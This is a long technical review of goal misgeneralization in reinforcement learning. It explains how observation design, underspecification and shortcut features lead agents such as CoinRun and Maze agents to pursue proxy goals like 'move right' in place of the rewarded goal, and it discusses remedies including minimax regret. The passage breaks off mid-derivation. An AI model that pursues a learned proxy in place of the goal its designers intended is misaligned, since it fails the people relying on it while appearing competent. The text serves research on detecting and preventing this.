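# How observation design shapes which proxy goals reinforcement learning agents acquire

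## What an agent observes and how it can learn the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in a world such as a video game, a simulated maze or a robot's workbench. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, which the designer has arranged to be high when things go as intended. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent ends up with a policy, a rule that turns its input into its next action. In most recent work the policy is a neural network.

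An agent can collect nearly all the available reward in training and still learn to pursue a proxy, something that merely correlated with success. In the best-known case, an agent trained to reach a coin at the end of a game level kept running to the end, past the coin, after researchers moved it. Which proxy an agent learns depends partly on what it can observe. The designer chooses the camera angle, crop, resolution, colour channels, measured features and how much history the agent can access. These choices make up the observation design, and they raise the question of whether withholding part of the view can keep an agent from learning the wrong goal.

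### State, observation and policy

The state, s, is the complete condition of the agent's world at one moment, including whatever no camera shows. The observation, o, is what the agent receives as input. An observation function O links the two:

o = O(s)

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) used this split to isolate the effect of the input. They kept the states, actions, rewards and laws of motion fixed and varied only the observation function from level to level. Each observation, h(f(s), g_θ(s)), combines features from f that stay the same in every level with decorative features from g_θ that change with the level θ. Both carry information about the same state, so an agent could in principle use either to choose its actions.

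A policy has no access to s itself. It can depend on the current observation and, if the agent has memory, on earlier observations and on its own earlier actions:

a_t = π(o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

An agent responds the same way to two situations that produce the same history of inputs, even if they differ in ways it can't observe. Observation design can influence the agent only by determining which situations it can tell apart. The reward can still depend on differences the agent can't observe, because the training software can compute it from the state. For example, a designer can reward an agent for reaching an object that its camera barely resolves.

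### Wrong goals and lost skills

The intended goal is what the designer wants the agent to pursue and what the agent is rewarded for in training. A proxy goal is something that coincided with the intended goal in training and that the agent pursues instead. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, a failure in which the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it were maximising some other reward, and so gets little of the real one. An agent that stops acting sensibly in the new setting has a capability failure instead.

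Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both failures in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, and in training it could follow an expert partner that visited them in the right order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead left the view unchanged and replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that partner through the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, scoring worse than if it had stood still.

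The reward was correct throughout. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this problem from goal misspecification, in which the goal people give a system is already an imperfect proxy for what they want.

Langosco and colleagues formally distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failure by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. Either something pursuing a goal produced it, or a fixed mechanism with no goal did. If the first explanation fits the path better and reward is low, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. In a small gridworld, their method assigned a probability of 0.9999 to a policy being goal-directed when it walked to the goal's old position, and 0.07 when a policy got stuck after a change of starting point. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, if necessary after a little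 tuning. Otherwise, they count the failure as one of capability.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that neither definition says in general how low "low reward" is. The newest formal version, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), requires the agent to be optimal for the training objective in training, and in new settings to be optimal for some other goal and "very suboptimal" for the original, but it still sets no threshold. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) does set a numerical threshold, C, and applies it to the test setting. A level cannot distinguish the proxy from the true goal if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing, at strength C, if some proxy-optimal policy falls more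 than C short of the best achievable true return. This formalises the separating test, a setting in which the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour.

### A wrong goal or a wrong cue

An agent can also fail while pursuing the right goal if it relies on a spurious cue, a feature of the input that predicts the right action in training but isn't what makes that action right. Suppose a designer trains a robot by rewarding it for reaching a box, in rooms where a lamp always stands beside the box. The robot may have learned to seek lamps, which is a proxy goal, or it may have learned to seek the box and use the lamp to find it.

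If a tester moves the lamp to the opposite corner, a robot that seeks the lamp and a robot that uses it as a pointer to the box will both drive to the lamp, so the drive alone doesn't show which goal a robot has learned. If the box is in plain view from the lamp, the robot using the lamp as a pointer will then turn and go to the box, while the lamp-seeking robot will stay. Separating the lamp from the box is therefore not enough to distinguish the two. The agent must also keep its driving skills in the test room and receive evidence, in a form it can interpret, that the cue has failed.

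The sphere experiment comes close to meeting that standard. The agent's observation included its past reward, so it kept receiving a signal that its partner was wrong, but it followed the partner anyway. This is evidence that its goal was to follow the partner rather than to find the right order using the partner as a guide. The evidence is not conclusive, because the partner never erred in training, so the agent had no chance to learn that a penalty could mean its partner was wrong.

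The maze in *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) falls on the other side of the line, or at least nearer to it. The agent sees a green or purple signal in the first cell, then walks down a corridor to a fork and must choose the exit of the same colour. It receives +1 for the right exit, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. It observes its own location at every step but the signal only at the start, and it has memory. Once it has settled on one route for green and another for purple, it can choose the exit from its location alone and forget the signal, which one would expect it to remember. When the researchers then put ice in the middle of the corridor, the agents slipped from one route to the other and could no longer pick the right exit.

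Suau and colleagues call the mechanism policy confounding, because the agent's own policy creates the correlation that misleads it. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, stresses that such habits work only along the agent's usual paths, even though the environment itself has not changed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the same distinction between shortcut reward functions and shortcut policies. The agent's behaviour on the ice is not enough to show which of the two it learned, since the goal "take the exit on my side" would also explain it. Showing the signal again after the slip would be a better test.

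### Why training leaves the choice open

Many policies often fit the same training data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this condition underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. They retrained systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records with only minor changes, in some cases just a new random seed. The retrained versions of each system performed similarly on ordinary test data but differently on stress tests.

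They separate underspecification from a structural conflict, where the best possible training score requires the bad cue. Their example of a structural conflict is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks held information that the photograph otherwise lacked, so ignoring them would reduce accuracy. Where the problem is only underspecification, a policy that never uses the cue can score just as well in training, so hiding the cue need not lower the score.

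Song and colleagues described a family of such equivalent solutions for a simple linear control task with a single training level. A policy can put weight α on the stable part of the observation and 1 − α on the level's decoration, and it takes the same actions on the training level for every α. Only the policy with α = 1 still works when the decoration changes. For a one-step version of the task, they proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot remove the decorative component introduced by random initialisation.

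Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous if two goals have the same optimal policies throughout it. They prove that in such an environment, a training method that may return any fully capable agent may return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. An agent can also learn the wrong goal when some training levels distinguish it from the true one. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that a share α of training levels distinguishes the proxy from the true goal. A policy that pursues only the proxy loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that this policy is therefore an acceptable result of training if training may stop anywhere within ε of the optimum and α is no larger than ε.

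An agent can learn the wrong goal even when it sees its whole environment. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a fully visible gridworld where it had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. After training on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, the agent was given 200-step episodes and kept collecting shields at the expense of apples long after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not do this.

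The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to arrive at some solutions before others, breaks the tie. Langosco and colleagues expected learned proxies to use simpler features than the intended goal, or to offer more frequent reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, have since measured such tendencies on a larger scale. They trained 298 agents to fetch objects of a given colour and shape in random mazes, some of them on two objects in succession, and then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects. Training had not specified which object to choose in most of these pairs. Even so, a model with one score per object, fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices, predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs about 90% of the time. Shape counted for more than colour, and among individual features a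 cross counted for most and black for least. Brown and Young attribute that order to the type of image network they used, so it may not apply to other agents. Each agent also had only one random seed. The finding that the agents' preferences outside training had a structure is firmer than the particular order.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, describe a cue's influence on a network in terms of its predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer in training, and its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. A large patch of colour is more available than a small outline, even if both indicate the right answer equally often.

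To vary the two independently, they generated artificial data with two hidden features. The core feature gave the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature did so equally often or less. They embedded both in a 100-dimensional input and made the shortcut more available by scaling up its signal. A statistically optimal classifier also uses the shortcut to the extent that it helps, so they counted only reliance beyond that level as bias.

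When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was sufficiently more available, they relied on it even though it was right less often than the core feature. This is the paper's main result, and it means that knowing how often each cue is right is not enough to predict what a network will learn. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and more layers made it stronger.

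An idealised wide network with one hidden layer is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product a × μ, where a is the cue's availability and μ measures its predictivity. The value of μ is half the distance between the centres of the two classes, in units of spread (1.28 for a cue that is right 90% of the time, 1.64 for one that is right 95%).

The same thing happened with images. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied on the larger of two coloured shapes even when the smaller one was more predictive. In photographs of birds against land or water, it relied on the background more than the background's predictive value warranted. The researchers then changed what the network observed by enlarging the bird, cutting away patches of background or removing the background's colour. These changes shifted which features the network used, and accuracy rose on photographs where the bird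 and background did not match.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, attribute part of the effect to how fast networks learn shortcuts. In their analysis, the error along each direction of the data shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where t is training time, η is the learning rate and λ is a strength determined jointly by the data and the network. Shortcuts that dominate the training set have large λ, so the network learns them first. They also keep a larger share of influence after training converges. On real image sets, Lim and colleagues again found that shortcuts were less predictive and more available than the features that define the task. They disagree with the earlier work about linear networks. In their analysis, these networks also favour the majority's shortcut when the examples within each group vary a good deal. The proof by Hermann and colleagues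 assumed that this variation is small.

All of this comes from classification with fixed data. A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data, and the maze with the two coloured exits shows that its habits can make a cue more predictive. Applying the two quantities to agents is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

### A robot, a box and a lamp

In a numerical version of the example, the designer rewards the invented robot for reaching the box. In training, a lamp marks the box in 100% of rooms, the camera image shows the box's shape recognisably in 95%, and the box lies to the north in 90%. For simplicity, the example assumes that a robot looking for the shape fails in any room where it cannot recognise it. The table gives the share of training rooms in which each rule, used alone, succeeds.

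| What the robot receives | Follow the lamp | Go to the box's shape | Go north | Best single rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp visible, sharp image | 100% | 95% | 90% | Lamp |
| Lamp hidden, sharp image | not possible | 95% | 90% | Shape |
| Lamp hidden, coarse image | not possible | 60% | 90% | North |

Hiding the lamp helps because the best remaining rule is the intended one. Coarsening the image as well is worse than hiding the lamp alone, because it damages the cue that the designer wanted the robot to use.

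In the middle row, shape leads north by only five points, and the robot may still learn to go north because doing so takes almost no visual processing. Under the formula for the idealised network, north would overtake shape once it was about 1.3 times as available (1.64 divided by 1.28). The formula was not made for robots, but the margin is thin. Loose training can have the same result. The box is somewhere other than north in only 10% of rooms, so a run that stops within ten points of the optimum can end with a robot that always drives north.

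A neural network can also combine rules. Suppose the robot goes to the shape when it recognises one and north otherwise, and its chance of recognising the shape doesn't depend on where the box is. Adding "otherwise go north" to the shape rule raises the success rate from 95% to 99.5% with the sharp image, and from 60% to 96% with the coarse one. Blurring the camera therefore greatly increases the benefit of also learning the proxy, but the policy can still keep the intended goal.

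A test to distinguish the rules would put the lamp in the east and the box in the south, with the lamp visible and the camera sharp. The direction the robot drives then indicates which rule it learned, though if it drives east, it still needs the follow-up test at the lamp.

### When hiding a variable removes a proxy

The table assumes that hiding the lamp removes it as a proxy. In general, hiding a variable removes a proxy only if the agent cannot infer that variable from its remaining input and cannot follow the proxy without observing it.

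An agent can learn to "go north" without observing which way north is. A robot that always starts with the same heading can drive north with its camera off. Song and colleagues note that agents can exploit a predictable world and act without using their observations. Suau and colleagues list earlier experiments in which agents acted on timers, their own posture or the sequence of their past actions. Masking part of an image doesn't stop an agent from following a memorised sequence of moves.

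The first half fails when there are leaks, which are hidden variables that the agent can still infer from the rest of its input. Friedl and colleagues describe a weather-reporting system that doesn't measure sunshine. It does measure temperature, rainfall and wind, which sunshine affects, so the system may still be able to guess how sunny it is. Similarly, a mask over the robot's lamp leaves the lamp's glow visible on the wall.

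Training itself creates some leaks. In the maze with the coloured exits, the location of an agent that moves at random carries no information about the signal, so a designer who checked for leaks at that stage would find none. Once the agent has settled on its two routes, its location is enough to identify the signal.

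## CoinRun: an agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun, a video game in which running right is nearly always a good idea, closely parallels the example of the robot that could drive north with its camera off. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built the game for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well agents handle levels they have never seen. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, beyond pits, saws and moving enemies. The attempt ends if the character touches a hazard or 1,000 steps pass, and the agent receives a reward only for reaching the coin. The levels are procedurally generated, meaning an algorithm builds each one from a random number, so an agent can train on as many different levels as the designer likes.

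In every ordinary level, the coin is at the end, so an agent trying to get the coin behaves the same way as one trying to reach the end. Langosco and colleagues separated the two goals by moving the coin after training.

### What the agent sees

At every step the agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour image centred on its character, so the level scrolls past as the character moves. *Network Randomization* (2019), which used the same game, also describes this agent-centred view. The image shows only part of a level. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues examine the inner workings of a trained CoinRun agent and describe a jump that failed because the target platform had dropped below the field of view. The papers that introduced the game and its later version do not state how much of a level is visible at once, but the end wall and the coin generally come into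 view only late in a level.

A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. In the original game, Cobbe and colleagues painted two small squares in the top left corner of the image, with shades that showed the character's horizontal and vertical speed. Agents could also learn from several recent frames or by using memory, but they learned fastest with the squares. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues later included CoinRun in Procgen, a set of 16 such games, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They removed the squares and noted that this made CoinRun significantly harder.

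Langosco and colleagues used the Procgen version and gave their agent neither a memory nor a stack of recent frames, so it had to choose each action from a single frame. Once a coin had scrolled out of the frame, the agent's input contained no record of it.

The centred view also affects how to interpret the test. Hilton and colleagues point out that the coin never appears in the left half of the image during training, because it is always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin is placed in the middle of a level, it enters the left half as soon as the agent passes it. An agent that doesn't turn back may therefore be failing partly because it doesn't recognise a coin in that position. This explanation is weaker when the coin is straight ahead, although even then the coin lacks the wall that always stood next to it in training.

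### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always next to the wall at the right end of each level. In the test levels, they put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still jumped over pits and dodged enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Agents trained from different random seeds behaved the same way.

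They then trained several agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Randomising just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomising more reduced it further. They measured loss of skill separately, as the share of ordinary levels in which the agent died or got stuck, so that it wouldn't be counted as the same failure.

### How often an agent hits the coin by accident

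An agent that runs right will bump into many misplaced coins on its way, so its raw score is weak evidence that it was trying to get them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, followed Langosco's training recipe and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that ignored the image and switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right collected it in 55.50%.

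With that many levels, chance would shift either figure by only a few tenths of a point, so it doesn't explain the gap of 3.63 points. Armstrong and colleagues think the gap plausibly arose because the agent could avoid enemies and pits and the script couldn't, so it needn't mean that the agent had learned to seek the coin. In one level they show, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind the agent.

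Shah and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison. They took an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level and made the coin invisible at test time. The agent got nearly the same reward as it did with a visible coin. Since the same agent, with the same skills, played both versions, the small difference in reward shows that seeing the coin hardly mattered.

One result, however, suggests that even agents trained without any randomly placed coins may have kept a weak attraction to the coin. They missed it less often than Langosco and colleagues estimated an agent would if it treated the coin as invisible. Armstrong and colleagues report that an author of the earlier paper confirmed that the two groups used different baselines, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The invisible-coin test deserves the most weight because it changed only whether the agent could see the coin.

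Shah and colleagues also gave their agents a memory, used a different training algorithm and trained them on nearly 100 million levels. Their agents still failed, so the failure doesn't depend on the agent seeing only a single still frame. In their version, spreading the training coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to collect coins anywhere in the test levels.

A rough calculation shows how small an incentive changed the learned goal. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits 59% of the randomly placed ones, it misses 41%. When only 2% of training levels have randomly placed coins, an agent that ignores the coin loses about 0.02 × 0.41, or 0.8%, of the available reward. This estimate combines figures from two studies, so it gives only the order of magnitude. But if a loss of under 1% was enough to teach the agent to pursue the coin, the coin can't have been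 very hard to see, and ordinary training never required the agent to look for it.

### Move right, or move to the wall

An agent that ignores the coin may have learned to move right or to move to the wall. To distinguish these goals, Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's actor, which chooses actions, and its critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Proximal policy optimization, the training algorithm, updates both and makes an action more likely when it leads to a better result than the critic estimated.

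Researchers compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also mapped which pixels most influenced the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although they note that the coin may still have had some influence.

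To test what the actor had learned, the researchers made the end wall permeable. An agent seeking the wall should stop there or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, so the actor had learned to move right. The critic, however, had learned to value the wall. In a typical episode, its estimate peaked while the agent was still just to the left of the wall.

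The fact that the agent didn't stop is stronger evidence than what it did beyond the wall, because it had never seen that part of the world in training. The split between actor and critic is hard to reconcile with any simple theory in which the observation determines the proxy, since both received the same images and even shared the layers that process them. Their jobs may explain the difference. The critic has to estimate how near the reward is, and the wall is a good visible sign of that, whereas the actor only has to choose a direction.

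Hilton and colleagues had earlier found an apparently opposite result. They trained their agent on ordinary levels of the original game, and a coin detector inside its network fed into the critic's estimate of the chance of success. In one instance, a yellow-brown curve in the background, next to a wall, raised that estimate from 95% to 98%, apparently because the network misclassified the curve as a coin.

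They also explain that such evidence is hard to interpret because coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by two points when the end comes into view. The critic could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall, and the result would be much the same. A critic can therefore respond to the coin in ordinary levels even if the agent has no tendency to seek the coin when it lies elsewhere.

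### Cheese in the corner

A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues is evidence against the objection that the CoinRun agent ignored the coin because the coin was out of view for most of each level. In Procgen's Maze game, the agent is a mouse that looks for cheese, and in the standard version it sees the whole maze. The researchers trained the mouse with the cheese always in the upper right corner and then placed the cheese at random. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, even though the cheese was on screen from the first step.

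They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training and gradually enlarged that region from size 1 to size 16. As the region grew, agents did better in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers because the cheese was no longer always in the corner. CoinRun agents needed much less variation, and none of these experiments explains the difference.

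The two views may have encouraged different proxies. CoinRun's scrolling frame is centred on the agent and gives no fixed reference for its position in the level, and the agent learned to go in a direction. The maze agent, a mouse, saw the whole maze, including the corner, and learned to go to that place. But the games differ in many other ways, and Langosco and colleagues didn't vary the view within one game. Agents in the maze don't always learn a location instead of a visual goal, either. When a mouse was trained on randomly placed yellow lines, position couldn't serve as a proxy, and the mouse later usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

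### Keys in the inventory display

Their third game, Keys and Chests, adapts a Procgen game called Heist. The agent walks through a maze collecting keys. Each key opens one chest, and the agent is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth fetching. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent took a detour to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it had no use for half of them. The detour delayed the remaining reward, and the training objective gives less weight to later rewards.

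Even in training, this proxy did not perfectly match the intended goal, because collecting keys alone gave no reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may have learned it because they picked up keys more often than they opened chests, and because picking up a key in training usually led to a reward.

The observation design also caused a separate failure. The game shows the keys the agent is carrying in the top right corner of the screen. Without this display, an agent with no memory couldn't tell how many keys it had. But the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the displayed keys while chests remained unopened.

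The designer added the key display to help the agent act well, but the agent came to treat the displayed keys as a target. Langosco and colleagues don't say why, but a plausible reason is the change in the numbers of keys and chests. Keys were scarce and chests common in training, so the agent would soon have spent each key, and the display would seldom have held many. In the test the keys piled up. Showing the count as a number, or in a separate input, would presumably have prevented this error, but it would not have stopped the agent from collecting every real key in the maze.

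### Making an agent blind to chosen objects

Hilton and colleagues tried a different way of restricting what an agent perceives. They edited the network of a trained CoinRun agent to make it blind to particular hazards, though it still received the complete image. Within one layer they had found directions, or patterns of activity, that corresponded to saws, coins and enemies moving left. They changed only the weights of the next layer, so that it no longer received the chosen pattern.

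They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded how often each hazard made it fail. They also ran the unedited agent on levels with invisible saws.

| Agent and test | Failed at a saw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to ignore saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
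| Original agent, invisible saws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits were well targeted. The agent blinded to saws avoided enemies about as well as before. Blinding it to enemies moving left also increased collisions with those moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn round. But the blindness was incomplete, since the agent failed at invisible saws about two and a half times as often as the edited agent failed at visible ones. Further edits couldn't achieve more than about 50% blindness without damaging other abilities, so the network must have had other ways of detecting saws.

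This is a leak inside the network, so removing an object from the image is more thorough than removing one internal pattern that represents it, at least when nothing else in the image reveals the object. In the experiment, blinding the trained agent took away its ability to avoid saws but left it heading in the same direction. Hilton and colleagues didn't blind an agent to the coin or the wall, and they made their edits after training, so their results don't show which goal an agent would learn if it were blind to either from the start.

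### What masking the frame could change

Masking parts of the observation probably wouldn't prevent the agent from learning to "move right", because that proxy hardly depends on anything in the picture. As long as the obstacles stay visible, the rule "go right and avoid obstacles" earns exactly as much in training as before. Hiding the coin would leave this rule unaffected and make it impossible to learn to seek the coin by sight. Hiding the end wall would remove a landmark for the critic, but the actor could still move right without it.

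Much of the proxy remains even when the agent can see nothing. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on fully masked images to find the score trivially achievable in each game. In CoinRun, the blind agent scored 5 out of 10. Since the only reward is 10 points for the coin, it reached the coin in about half of the levels. An agent that has no memory and always receives the same blank image can only choose its actions with the same odds at every step. In Heist, the blind agent scored 2 out of 10 on the hard setting.

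Masking therefore removes the agent's skills and its ability to find the coin well before it removes the tendency to go right. The fixed controls and starting side build that direction into the game.

None of these CoinRun studies trained agents on different observations and then compared how often they sought the coin. The invisible-coin test by Shah and colleagues comes closest, but it changed the observations only after training, so it measured what a trained agent was using but not what it would have learned from different observations.

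To fill this gap, researchers could train agents with a wider frame, a hidden end wall or a much larger coin, then test them all on the same levels with randomly placed coins. The larger coin might help, since enlarging the bird in photographs made image classifiers rely on it more. But ordinary CoinRun training never includes a level where noticing the coin changes the best route, so agents could still ignore a larger coin. That seems more likely, given that the mouse walked to the corner even with the cheese in full view.

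### Remedies that change the training

The remedies that have worked provide evidence that the proxy is wrong, which a mask can't do. Placing the coin at random does this directly. Armstrong and colleagues tried to do it without any new reward. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, compared images from 50 test levels with what the agent had seen in training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. After a person chose the coin reward and the agent trained on it a little longer, the agent collected 71.70% of randomly placed coins. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, collected 65.42%.

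These are clear gains over 59.13%, and in one level the improved agent turned back for a coin that the standard agent had left behind. But the algorithm isn't public, so other researchers can't tell which part of it produced the gains. ACE also used the last two images and a grey bar marking the last action. Because its observations changed along with its training, the result is not evidence that the extra frame helped.

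Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed a more general remedy in 2025, minimax regret. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the amount by which its expected reward, V, falls short of the best possible in that level:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Ordinary training seeks the highest average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax regret instead seeks the policy with the smallest regret when an adversary chooses the mixture, Λ, to make that regret as large as possible:

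min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

If a mouse always heads for the corner, its regret is high in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. The adversary selects those mazes without the designer having to know what the proxy is, and the mouse trains on them until ignoring the cheese no longer yields high reward.

Their theorem shows that ordinary training may settle on the proxy when few training levels separate it from the true goal. By the same theorem, if a share β of the levels in deployment separates the goals at strength C, measured in reward, the resulting policy can fall more than β × C short of the best achievable reward. For example, if β is 90% and C is half the maximum reward, the shortfall would exceed 45% of the maximum.

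A second theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum comes within ε of the best achievable true reward in deployment, for any mixture of levels. An agent that can observe which level it is in could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that optimum has regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore in any mixture.

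The guarantee holds only if the adversary can reach every relevant level and the reward is correct even in unusual ones. It also depends on what the agent can observe. Suppose two mazes look identical to the mouse, but the cheese is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and the mouse gets only one try. No policy can always find the cheese in both, so the best the mouse can do is choose at random, which leaves a regret of one half in each maze.

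Abdel Sadek and colleagues adjust the guarantee for agents with a partial view to allow for this unavoidable regret. Masking the cheese would create such pairs of mazes. Minimax regret therefore works best when the agent can see whatever distinguishes the true goal from the proxy, and a mask that hides the true goal would undermine it.

The researchers tested the idea in three small grid mazes: one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. The agents received grids of yes-or-no values instead of pictures, so they had no colours or textures to decode. The researchers varied the share of separating levels in training from none to 10%, trained other agents only on separating levels for comparison, and tested every agent on separating levels.

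With ordinary training, the agents in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests pursued the proxy until about 10% of the training levels separated it from the true goal. In the environment with the dish, 1% was enough to stop agents from pursuing the proxy. Since the threshold varies this much, the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun seems specific to that game and training setup. The results also suggest that an easily readable observation doesn't by itself prevent goal misgeneralization.

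The regret-based methods did better in most cases. One stores levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high and replays them during training. ACCEL, a more flexible method, also generates new levels by randomly changing the stored ones. In the corner maze, every regret-based method trained agents to pursue the intended goal when 1% of levels were separating. ACCEL did so at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, provided it was given the best achievable reward in each level.

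If the starting mixture had no separating levels, the adversary could find them only if its changes could create them. When those changes included moving the cheese, ACCEL prevented the failure even if the cheese was in the corner in every starting level.

A designer rarely knows the best achievable reward and has to estimate it. The researchers used the highest reward the agent had ever obtained in a level as their estimate, but this worked badly in Keys and Chests. When chests are scarce, an agent seldom gets a high reward by luck, so the estimate can be too low. The adversary then favoured the wrong levels, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

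## Scoreboards and backgrounds: what agents memorise when levels are few

Song and colleagues compared agents trained on different views of the same levels in *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a video game that shows a scoreboard with a running timer in the top left corner of the screen. They trained an agent on 47 levels, rewarding it for horizontal progress, and tested it on 11 levels it had never seen.

### The Sonic scoreboard

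Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a network's output, highlighted the scoreboard. The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached a reward of 5,000, the mark at which they stopped training the ordinary agent. The scoreboard shows nothing of the terrain, so this agent can't have been reacting to obstacles. In effect, it learned which buttons to press at each scoreboard reading. This works because the game responds to the same moves in the same way every time, so an agent with a fixed routine reaches the same place at the same timer reading. In a new level, the same reading comes at a different obstacle.

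When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on the test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 (8%) for NatureCNN, a small image network, and from 1,130 to 1,250 (11%) for IMPALA, a deeper one. Both gains are at least twice the standard deviation between runs, which was 40.

Hiding the scoreboard therefore helped, but not much. Even the better agent earned only a quarter as much reward on the test levels as on the training levels, although scores from different levels aren't strictly comparable. The saliency maps also highlighted clouds and background textures. These slide backward as the character runs forward, so an agent that can't see the timer can still use them to track its progress.

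Song and colleagues call this failure observational overfitting, meaning that the agent comes to depend on parts of the observation that have no bearing on how the game works. As far as anyone has shown, the scoreboard was a spurious cue rather than a proxy goal, since nothing suggests that the agent was trying to make it show a particular reading.

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces part of the problem to the critic, which estimates future reward. Two levels may call for the same first move but offer different amounts of reward, so the critic has to recognise which level it is in. If the actor and critic share a network, as they usually do when the input is an image, the features that identify the level also reach the actor. A similar problem occurs in robotics. In *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026),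 critics trained on successful demonstrations estimated progress mostly from the robot's own physical state and made little use of the camera images.

### Why a few levels allow many solutions

In the formal set-up by Song and colleagues, levels differ only in their decoration, g_θ(s). If R_θ(π) is the reward that policy π earns in level θ, the generalization gap after training on n levels is

gap(π) = (1/n) Σ R_θᵢ(π) − E_θ[R_θ(π)]

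The gap is the average reward over the training levels minus the expected reward over all levels. A policy that ignores the decoration earns the same reward on every level and has a gap of zero, so any real gap must come from the decoration.

A linear example shows why training doesn't remove that dependence. Suppose an agent has m training examples with d input values each, and needs weights w that satisfy Xw = Y, where X holds the inputs and Y the right answers. If d is larger than m, some nonzero v satisfies Xv = 0, so w + v fits the examples exactly as well as w. With images, d is in the thousands, even when a few numbers would describe the state of the game. Gradient descent that starts from zero settles on the solution with the smallest weights, but that solution can still use the decoration.

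A small calculation shows how the number of levels matters. Let the right action be a number x. Every level displays x in one shared input, and each level also displays it in a decorative input of its own, which is zero in all other levels. An agent that puts weight w₀ on the shared input and wᵢ on the decoration of level i acts correctly in training if

w₀ + wᵢ = 1 for every training level i

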